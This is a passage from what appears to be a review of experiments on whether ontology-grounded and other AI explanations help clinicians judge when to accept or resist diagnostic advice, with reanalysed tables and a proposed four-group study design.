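| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Empowerment | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants also felt more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them easier to understand. These trees were slightly simpler, but the advantage in classification and inspection remained after Confalonieri and colleagues allowed for complexity. In those two tasks, they found no sign that accuracy depended on whether the trees were about loans or heart disease. In the empowerment task, accuracy improved mainly for the loan trees.

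Both groups of trees were explanations of the same kind, so we can attribute the difference to the ontology with some confidence, which we can't do for most of the experiments with clinicians.

However, the researchers marked answers against the tree, not the neural network. The ontology-based loan tree left out education, so a participant who saw it and answered that education made no difference would have been marked right, even if the network relied on education heavily. A tree that is easier to read can therefore leave people with a clear but false belief about the model.

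More accurate reading can also outweigh a small loss of fidelity. The ontology-based heart-disease tree had a fidelity of 88%, and the standard tree 89%. If people applied these trees as accurately as participants did in the classification task, and their reading errors were unrelated to the trees' own errors, they would reach the network's answer in about 84% of cases with the ontology-based tree and 79% with the standard one.

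These results do not measure reliance, because participants received no recommendation that they could accept or reject. The result supports one step in the verification account, since a tree that takes half as long to use takes less effort to check. But people who read an explanation quickly and feel sure of it may also be easier to persuade.

### Moving towards advice that is always right

Health workers changed their estimates more when they saw an ontology-linked explanation. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) tested Doctor XAI, which uses ICD-9 to find its explanations, with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They kept 28 participants: 20 nurses, 5 doctors, a health care assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance call dispatcher.

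Participants read a patient's past diagnoses and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the model's prediction and gave a second estimate. Each participant did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with the prediction and an explanation, in random order.

The display showed each past diagnosis as a dot. In the version with an explanation, blue dots marked the conditions that had mattered to the prediction, and yellow dots marked conditions the patient did not have but that would have changed it. A short written summary appeared beside the dots.

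The same group later published a larger analysis of the same task, *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023). It covers 41 participants, including 26 nurses and 11 doctors.

| | 2022 (28 participants) | 2023 (41 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight of advice, prediction only | 0 | 0.12 |
| Median weight of advice, with explanation | 0.31 | 0.33 |
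| *p* for the difference in weight of advice | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| *p* for the difference in stated trust | 0.881 | 0.461 |
| *p* for the difference in intention to use the system | 0.076 | 0.231 |
| *p* for the difference in confidence gained | 0.869 | 0.566 |

In the 2022 results, a median of 0 means that at least half of the participants did not change their estimates when they saw only the prediction. The model gave a yes-or-no answer, which the researchers counted as 100%, so a participant who started at 40% and had a weight of advice of 0.31 would have finished at about 59%.

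The 2023 results shouldn't be counted as a replication. Several participants' comments are identical in the two papers, and the numbers in each profession are consistent with a sample of the original 28 people plus 13 more. The median for the prediction alone rose from 0 to 0.12 with this modest increase in sample size, which suggests how imprecise the earlier figure was.

The biggest limitation is that Panigutti and colleagues chose only patients whose heart attacks the model had correctly predicted, because they did not want its accuracy to complicate the experiment. Any upward change in a participant's estimate was therefore an improvement, and overreliance was impossible. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice remains to be tested. The verification and persuasion accounts both predict more movement towards right advice, so the result can't distinguish between them.

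There are other reasons for caution:

- Each participant judged only one patient with each display, so the result may depend heavily on which patients and explanations the researchers happened to choose.
- The control display had no explanation at all. A plain attribution with the same coloured dots and a written summary might have had the same effect.
- The researchers used the unsigned weight of advice, so a participant who found the explanation unconvincing and lowered the estimate would count as having followed the advice.
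- A clinician who fully accepted the prediction but thought that no patient's risk is ever 100% would still get a weight below 1.

Participants' stated trust did not change, although their behaviour did. Panigutti and colleagues suggest that participants may not have noticed the explanation's influence on their estimates. That is possible, but a few questions answered after a single patient are a crude measure of trust, and a sample of 28 or 41 could easily miss a modest difference.

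In written comments on the explanation, several participants said the ICD-9 codes were confusing and asked for fewer of them. One objected that the display only highlighted the riskier codes in the record and didn't explain the prediction. Others wanted the patient's age, symptoms and test results, the time between visits, or an indication of how often the model was right. One doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found that the decision took longer.

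The explanation changed participants' estimates even though many of them disliked it. This fits the persuasion account fairly well, although participants could have found something useful in the display despite disliking it. The comments also suggest that an ontology does not automatically supply familiar language. A nurse may never have had reason to learn the ICD codes that are familiar to the people who assign them.

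In an example from the 2023 paper, a rule predicts a heart attack because the patient has had a coronary artery widened, has coronary artery disease, and was not diagnosed with diabetic nerve damage at the last visit. The first two reasons are sensible, but the third is odd because diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack. If the researchers had recorded whether participants noticed the third reason was odd, they would have learned something about whether participants checked the explanation, which the weight of advice doesn't measure.

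Panigutti and colleagues used the comments to redesign the display. Doctors now see only the risk at first and must ask for an explanation, which starts with a sentence giving the relevant diseases and when they were diagnosed. The relevant diagnoses and the full history come later, and codes appear only when the doctor moves the mouse over a diagnosis. The redesign still doesn't show uncertainty, because the underlying model doesn't provide it.

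Ten members of the project team judged the new display against standard usability guidelines and preferred it to the old one. They had no medical background and made no decisions about patients during the evaluation, so we do not know whether the new display would change how health workers rely on the model.

### Adding clinical language to an attribution

Comparing an explanation with no explanation can't show whether medical content matters, because any explanation might raise acceptance. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used a more informative comparison. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians experienced in prescribing blood products before surgery made decisions before and after seeing a model's result alone, the result with a SHAP attribution, or the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each display came with six short patient cases, and the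 researchers balanced the order.

Clinicians accepted the advice most when they saw the clinical explanation. The increase was largest among senior doctors, the faculty members, whose mean weight of advice was 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation added. The residents' mean rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and then 0.73. The fellows' mean rose from 0.61 to 0.77, but the differences between their three displays were not significant.

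Experience seems to have made doctors more cautious about a result shown without an explanation, but not less influenced by a clinical explanation. Panigutti and colleagues found a hint of a similar pattern in the heart-attack experiment. Participants who were more familiar with the task changed their judgments less when they saw only the prediction (a correlation of −0.58), but the researchers found no comparable correlation when participants saw the explanation.

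This experiment comes closest of these to testing whether clinical content adds something to an attribution. An ontology might not have the same effect, because a clinical explanation can come from an expert, a guideline or a language model, none of which has to follow an ontology's structure. The fullest display also contained more material than the others, so the extra text might account for some of the increase.

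Clinicians could have reached a weight of 0.73 because they understood the prediction better or merely because they found it more impressive. Acceptance also rose with trust, satisfaction and usability scores, as one would expect in either case.

### Right and wrong advice in melanoma diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues tested their melanoma classifier with clinicians who saw both right and wrong predictions. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The 116 people who completed the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant who specialised in skin cancer screening.

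Each clinician diagnosed about 15 images of skin lesions three times. Between July and October 2022, they worked without AI and selected criteria from the ontology to justify each diagnosis. They saw the same lesions with the classifier's diagnosis in November, and with both the diagnosis and an explanation in December. At least two weeks separated the stages, and the researchers did not tell the clinicians that the lesions were the same.

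| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the classifier was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was 12% higher, and their trust in the classifier's decisions 18% higher, when they saw the explanation than when they saw the classifier's diagnosis alone. Their accuracy hardly changed (*p* = 0.34). Of the 116 clinicians, 52 did better with the explanation, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

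Agreement with the classifier rose by 2.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), which was not. The data are compatible with no increase in overreliance and also with an increase of 10 points, so they don't show that the explanation did no harm. The interval is wide because each clinician saw fewer than three wrong diagnoses on average.

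The published figures allow a rough estimate of discrimination. If the classifier was right about 81% of the lesions that clinicians saw, which would match its balanced accuracy, their agreement with its correct diagnoses must have risen from about 80% to 82% when the explanation was added. That would put d′ at 0.52 with the diagnosis alone and 0.46 with the explanation, and the criterion, c, would fall from −0.59 to −0.69. On these numbers, clinicians accepted the classifier's advice slightly more readily and became no better at telling when it was wrong. The estimate uses group averages and the change in d′ could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that discrimination got worse. But it also shows no sign of the improvement that the verification account predicts.

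The accuracy results suggest the same conclusion. Clinicians' agreement with the classifier rose by 2.4 percentage points and their accuracy by 0.9. Because the classifier is right 81% of the time, accepting the extra advice at random would have raised accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The design makes it hard to attribute even these small changes to the ontology. Everyone saw the explanation last, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of practice, a third look at the same lesion or growing used to the classifier. The final stage also introduced the criteria, the outlined regions and the statements about strength of evidence together, along with a video on how to interpret them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the explanation's parts.

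The statements about strength of evidence apparently didn't help clinicians decide when to be sceptical. Mean trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the classifier's output was certain for at least one criterion and 6.96 when it was certain for none. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses differed only slightly (7.82 against 7.69).

Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the classifier. Across the two stages with AI, their average trust rating was 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust also rose somewhat with the overlap between the classifier's criteria and those the clinician had chosen months earlier (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because the classifier often gave the unhelpful criterion "melanoma simulator".

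Clinicians who trust a classifier more when it shares their reasons could be sensible, since a second observer who finds the same features provides some support, or they could be showing confirmation bias. Either way, a mismatch in criteria seems to be weak evidence that the classifier's diagnosis is wrong, because dermatologists themselves choose very different criteria for the same lesion. On a scale from 0 (no shared criteria) to 1 (identical criteria), the average overlap was only 0.28 between two clinicians who looked at the same lesion and 0.27 between clinicians and the classifier.

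The results for experience fit the verification account better. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the magnified examination of skin lesions, gained slightly more from the explanation (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group with the diagnosis alone, and lost the most accuracy when the explanation was added. People who don't know the criteria well can't use them to check a diagnosis, and may find them confusing.

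Chanda and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could use the diagnoses clinicians made without AI as first answers and calculate d′ for the cases where clinicians initially disagreed with the classifier. However, weeks passed between the stages, so clinicians might have changed some answers without any influence from AI. Each clinician saw one image twice within a stage, which could be used to roughly estimate this inconsistency.

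### The eye-tracking follow-up

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the later study with 76 participants, dermatologists did become more accurate with the explanation. Each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, with the classifier's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions in the same order with an explanation as well. A webcam tracked the eye movements of 51 participants at their own computers, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye-tracking device.

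The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain was 3.2 percentage points in the webcam group and a non-significant 2.3 points in the smaller group with the device.

The researchers offer several reasons why they found an improvement when the earlier study did not. Participants only had to give a diagnosis, without rating trust or confidence. The classifier was more accurate. The display also showed only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident, whereas the earlier one could show many. These reasons are plausible, but chance could also easily account for the difference between the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points, since the *p*-values imply that each has a standard error of about 1 point.

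The earlier version of the classifier derived the diagnosis from the criteria. The new version has separate outputs for the two, and learned the diagnosis partly from images with no recorded criteria. This improved its accuracy on new images, but the last step of the explanation, from criteria to diagnosis, is no longer faithful by construction. A dermatologist could see a convincing criterion that played no direct part in the prediction.

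Some of the improvement probably came from dermatologists accepting the classifier's diagnosis more often. Among the 753 diagnoses in each phase for which the article reports agreement, they agreed with the classifier in 644 (85.5%) when they saw only its diagnosis and in 658 (87.4%) when they also saw the explanation. The classifier's balanced accuracy on test images was 86.5%. If it did as well on the lesions in the study, the extra agreement would add about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy without any improvement in judgement, which is half of the observed gain. The other half could reflect better discrimination or a second look at the same lesions, because the explanation again came last for everyone.

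The researchers think seeing the images a second time is unlikely to matter much, and cite studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before. Those studies are mostly about radiology and address only memory of the images. A dermatologist could get better at the task, or more used to the classifier, without remembering any of the lesions.

The eye movements provide a little evidence about checking. When dermatologists saw the diagnosis alone, they made an average of 14.2 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one point) if they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 if they disagreed. With the explanation, these averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. They evidently looked harder at cases where they disagreed, although difficult lesions might cause both the disagreement and the longer look. The explanation added a few fixations whether they agreed or disagreed,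 as one would expect with more on the screen, but it barely widened the gap between the two.

When the classifier was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two displays in how long dermatologists looked at the lesion. Dermatologists might have looked longer if explanations prompted them to catch errors, but each saw only about two wrong diagnoses, so the researchers could have missed a difference. The main results also don't show how often dermatologists accepted wrong diagnoses with each display, which is the most relevant figure here.

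### How the studies compare

None of these experiments clearly combines clinicians, some wrong advice, a comparison with a non-ontology explanation and a measure of reliance.

| Study | Were participants clinicians? | Was some advice wrong? | Was the comparison a non-ontology explanation? | Was reliance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confalonieri and colleagues | No | Participants received no advice | Yes, trees built without the ontology | No |
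| Panigutti and colleagues, 2022 | Health workers, mostly nurses | No | No, prediction only | Yes, by weight of advice |
| Panigutti and colleagues, 2023 | Health workers, mostly nurses | No | No, prediction only | Yes, by weight of advice |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | Yes | Unclear | Yes, SHAP alone, but the clinical explanation need not have used an ontology | Yes, by change in decisions |
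| Chanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, diagnosis only | Yes, by agreement overall and with wrong diagnoses |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Yes | Yes | No, diagnosis only | Only indirectly, through accuracy and overall agreement |

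## What other trials of AI explanations with clinicians have found

Several trials have tested explanations built without an ontology by giving clinicians or medical students both right and wrong advice and reporting the effects separately for each. These trials are the best available guide to how large an effect an ontology-grounded explanation might have. Most of the recent trials tested text from a language model, which, like an ontology-grounded explanation, gives reasons in medical vocabulary.

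### Medical students choosing drugs

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, to each answer 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, the students divided 100 points among the drugs by how likely each was to be right, saw advice from GPT-4o (OpenAI's 2024 language model), and divided the points again. The advice was wrong in 27% of cases. About half of the students, chosen at random, also saw an explanation. All the students earned more for better answers.

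One question was about a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. The explanation compared the man's blood results with the recommended limits, classed him as very high-risk and gave reasons for starting with a statin such as atorvastatin.

When the advice was right, students who saw explanations put an average of 93.7 points on the right drug, compared with 87.4 for students who saw only the advice, a gain of 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.7). When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered the average on the right drug from 14.3 points to 9.4, a loss of 4.9 (1.8 to 8.0). Explanations raised the overall average by about 3.3 points because the advice was usually right.

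Khanna and colleagues also split the results by whether the student's first choice was right, which gives rough equivalents of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

| Average points on the right drug after advice | Advice only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First choice wrong, advice right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| First choice right, advice wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |

If these points are treated as proportions of advice accepted or resisted, explanations made students much more willing to accept advice (the criterion, c, falls from −0.51 to −1.00) but hardly any better at telling whether it was right (d′ rises only from 0.30 to 0.40). The estimate is rough because points are not decisions, and students could also move points to a drug that GPT-4o had not recommended.

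Khanna and colleagues go further and conclude that explanations impaired students' ability to tell good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But the size of a revision is a poor measure of judgement. Even without an explanation, students revised their answers more after wrong advice, presumably because it contradicted their first choice more often.

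Khanna and colleagues also tested whether students would be more cautious if the advice came with probabilities, as in the example above, instead of naming a single drug. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. They take this to mean that probabilities make explanations more harmful. But the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Among students who saw explanations of wrong advice, those who also saw probabilities still put more points on the right drug (11.6 against 7.3).

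One of their proposals is to show explanations only when the model is confident. In this experiment, GPT-4o was right in 74.4% of the cases that met their confidence threshold and in 73.4% of all cases. Because its confidence barely predicted whether it was right, such a rule would need a model with much better calibrated probabilities.

### Lay people and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four displays, first with lay people and then with physicians. One display showed only the model's prediction and confidence. The others added a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article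 from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

The 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The model was wrong about two of the 12. The table gives the change in accuracy from people's unaided answers, in percentage points.

| Display | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
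| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues found similar effects with medical students.

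We can also use these figures to estimate how accurate a model must be for persuasion alone to raise people's average accuracy. If an explanation raises their accuracy by *a* points when the model is right and lowers it by *b* points when the model is wrong, it raises their average accuracy whenever the model is right more than *b* / (*a* + *b*) of the time. That threshold is 44% for the medical students and 58% for the lay people, and almost any model a hospital would consider using exceeds both.

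The misleading explanations rarely contained invented features. In one case, the model mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma, and its explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Atypical moles often look irregular, so the reason was plausible even though the diagnosis was wrong. An ontology of melanoma criteria could produce the same explanation.

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images of skin conditions. The model was wrong on an average of 2.5 of the 12. Without its advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The advice raised this by 25.8 percentage points when they saw the prediction alone and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians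 did best with the prediction alone. But the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the model's errors, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. The evidence for this is weak, because the physicians were so rarely right without advice that their accuracy could not fall much. They made about 380 decisions with wrong advice. If their unaided accuracy on those images was also 11.5%, they would have got only about 44 right without advice, or 11 per display. A physician who could not identify a rash and copied the model's wrong diagnosis would have been wrong either way, so accuracy would not have changed. A better measure of resistance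 would be how often physicians adopted the wrong diagnosis.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the model was right. But this measure mixes acceptance of advice with skill, because a student who ignored wrong advice and then gave a different wrong diagnosis would also count as deferential. The finding that deferential participants were less accurate without AI therefore follows partly from the definition.

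Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). When the model was wrong, written explanations still improved this match, whereas the other displays weakened it. This is promising because physicians who know which of their diagnoses are unreliable can refer those patients or order more tests, even if the explanation hasn't made the diagnoses more accurate.

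### Formats of explanation in radiology

The strongest positive result for experienced specialists comes from a 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the rest received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

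Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. Neither the brief answer nor the ranked list improved significantly on working without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. They report how often radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's (or its top diagnosis, when it gave a ranked list), separately for sound and flawed explanations.

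| Output | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% with the brief answer, so these figures don't suggest that the reasoning helped them catch errors. They also accepted right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was flawed as when it was sound, which would be surprising if they were checking it closely.

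Part of the benefit came from GPT-4's own accuracy, since it was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it answered briefly. In the cases where GPT-4 performed equally well in all three formats, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the brief answer, which was not a significant difference. However, Spitzer and colleagues' regression on all the cases still favoured step-by-step reasoning after allowing for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (*p* = 0.016). The reasoning itself may therefore have helped, probably by persuading radiologists to accept more correct diagnoses.

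The ranked list looks much riskier, since radiologists accepted most of its wrong top diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. This is plausible, but GPT-4 was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the brief answer and four with step-by-step reasoning. The list's extra errors may have been in cases that radiologists also found difficult.

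An earlier trial, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), separated the correctness of the explanation from the correctness of the advice more carefully. It recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was wrong in 30% of cases. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct.

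Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, apparently because bad text put them off less than a bad heatmap did.

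Kayser and colleagues found the clearest benefit when participants saw text and a heatmap together, and the explanation was sound for right advice or flawed for wrong advice. Participants were then about 6 points more accurate than with no explanation. This is some of the best evidence that doctors can use a visible flaw in an explanation to catch an error.

When the AI suggested a wrong finding but gave a largely correct written explanation, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when it gave no explanation. How useful explanations are in practice would therefore depend on how often a model's errors come with visibly bad explanations. This trial can't provide that rate, because Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality.

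### Ten clinicians with very different responses

The effect of explanations can differ widely between clinicians even when the average effect is near zero. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate how far along a pregnancy was from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each clinician judged 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of earlier scans.

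The model's estimate reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3, not a significant change. Six clinicians improved with the explanation, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues compared the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired test on the published individual changes would be more appropriate, but it also gives a non-significant result (*p* of about 0.35).

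Because the estimates were in days, there was no fixed share of wrong advice, so Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's error with the error of the clinician's first estimate. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, or did not move towards it when it was further away. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was again not a significant difference.

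Much of the variation seems to have been in how readily clinicians accepted the model's estimates. One clinician agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians usually did better by following it. The second clinician wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's estimates. Explanations can evidently discourage clinicians from taking good advice, as well as persuade them to take bad advice.

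The task may have exaggerated these differences. Sonographers normally measure the fetal head and compare the result with a growth chart, and they had no training in judging age by eye. Everyone also saw the explanation last, as in the melanoma studies, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

### Expertise, attitude and order of presentation

More experienced clinicians seem somewhat less ready to accept advice. In the study by Küper and colleagues, the 223 dermatologists saw advice without explanations, and it was wrong for 5 of 24 lesions. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was right and fell by 7% when it was wrong. Those with more experience were slightly less likely to switch to right advice and slightly more likely to resist wrong advice, as we would expect if they were simply less inclined to accept any advice. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained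 about as much accuracy overall (0.7 points) as those with more (1.1 points).

Other research generally finds larger benefits for less experienced clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2023 trial by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations helped physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays but did not significantly help specialists. According to Küper and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues found that AI support helped clinicians at every level, especially those with limited experience. One would expect this pattern even if everyone used advice equally well, because less experienced clinicians make more mistakes that correct advice can fix.

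Wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians, as it did in work by Tschandl and colleagues that Küper and colleagues cite. Among Khanna and colleagues' medical students, those who were relatively accurate but unsure of themselves lost the most from explanations of wrong advice (12.4 points) and gained only 3.6 points from explanations of right advice. Students who were less accurate but confident gained 14.9 points and lost 3.7. This pattern makes sense because people with good first answers have more to lose, but these subgroup results are exploratory. The difference in harm between more and less accurate students could be due to chance, and none of the participants was an experienced physician.

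These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different effects of experience. Experience changes how often clinicians need advice, how readily they accept it, and perhaps how well they judge it. The trials provide reasonable evidence for the first two effects but little for the third.

Clinicians' general attitude to technology also affects acceptance. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the AI and relied on it more. They switched to correct advice more often but were also less likely to reject wrong advice. Interest in technology, a sense of control over it and enjoyment of demanding thought had no detectable effect.

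Nicolson and colleagues, by contrast, found that nothing they knew about clinicians beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit from explanations. With ten participants, they could have detected only very strong relationships. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that clinicians varied widely in how they responded to AI predictions, but that years of experience and other characteristics did not clearly predict these differences.

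Clinicians' opinions of an explanation after using it are an unreliable guide to its value. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, error fell more among those who found the explanations more helpful (a correlation of −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error). But they cite a study of prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful clinicians said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them. Kayser and colleagues' participants gave the written explanation the best average ranking, although it led to the most mistakes when the AI was wrong. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, but the two were equally accurate.

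The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians should see advice before or after forming their own opinion. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned the order and recommend that physicians commit to a diagnosis first. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. However, that measure has the weakness already described, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either physicians or lay people. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them early and did little after physicians had formed a hypothesis.

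Both findings could be true. If seeing advice early makes physicians more likely to accept it, the best time to show it depends on how accurate the model is and how much harm its errors cause.

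## Choosing the comparison groups and the cases

In a hypothetical study, a hospital has a model that uses vital signs, laboratory values and SNOMED CT diagnoses to estimate the chance that a ward patient will deteriorate in the next eight hours. It sends an alert when the estimate reaches 40%. The model resembles the one in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues), an interview study with 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses, where the display listed three main factors behind each alert. The hospital is considering an ontology-grounded explanation, so researchers test it by showing clinicians the charts of 40 past patients and asking whether each patient will deteriorate.

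### The four groups

One of the 40 is a 71-year-old woman on the day after a knee replacement. Her heart rate is 96, probably because of pain, and her other vital signs are normal. She had sepsis four years ago and recovered, but her record still lists three sepsis diagnoses and the model does not use their dates. It estimates her risk at 46%, 38 percentage points above its baseline of 8%. She did not deteriorate, so the alert was wrong.

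Every clinician sees her chart and the alert. The groups differ only in what appears below it.

| Group | Display below "High risk: 46%" |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | Nothing |
| Attribution over raw codes | Knee replacement +7; heart rate +6; age +5; all other inputs +20 |
| Ontology-grounded explanation | Sepsis +12; knee replacement +7; heart rate +6; all other inputs +13 |
| Sham ontology explanation | Asthma +12; opioid treatment +7; respiratory rate +6; all other inputs +13 |

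Each sepsis code contributes 4 points, too few for the raw-code group's top three. Grouping the codes under their shared parent gives sepsis 12 points and moves it to the top of the list. A clinician who then checks the chart will see that the sepsis is long over, and that without those 12 points the estimate would be about 34%, too low for an alert. The sham explanation lists the patient's mild asthma and morphine use, which are real but added almost nothing to her estimate.

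| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Raw codes and prediction only | The effect of a faithful explanation without an ontology |
| Ontology and raw codes | What the ontology adds to an explanation of the same model |
| Ontology and sham | Whether the reasons for this particular prediction matter, with length and vocabulary held equal |
| Sham and prediction only | The effect of medical-sounding text with no information about the prediction |
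| Ontology and prediction only | The total effect of the display, from all causes |
| Sham and raw codes | Little on its own, because vocabulary and information both differ |

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) uses "placebo study" for a comparison of a sham with a baseline and "placebo-controlled study" for a comparison of a sham with a working system. The four groups allow both comparisons.

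A study with only the prediction-only and ontology groups can't show that the ontology caused any improvement, because any explanation, or just the extra reading time, might have had the same effect, and data from those two groups can't rule this out. Some researchers make a worse mistake and compare the explanation mainly with no AI. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses with an average error of 1.14 units unaided and 0.89 with explained advice, a significant improvement. But the recommended dose alone had already reduced the error to 1.01, and the further gain was not significant. Similarly, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a prediction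 and only to 88.5% when an explanation was added.

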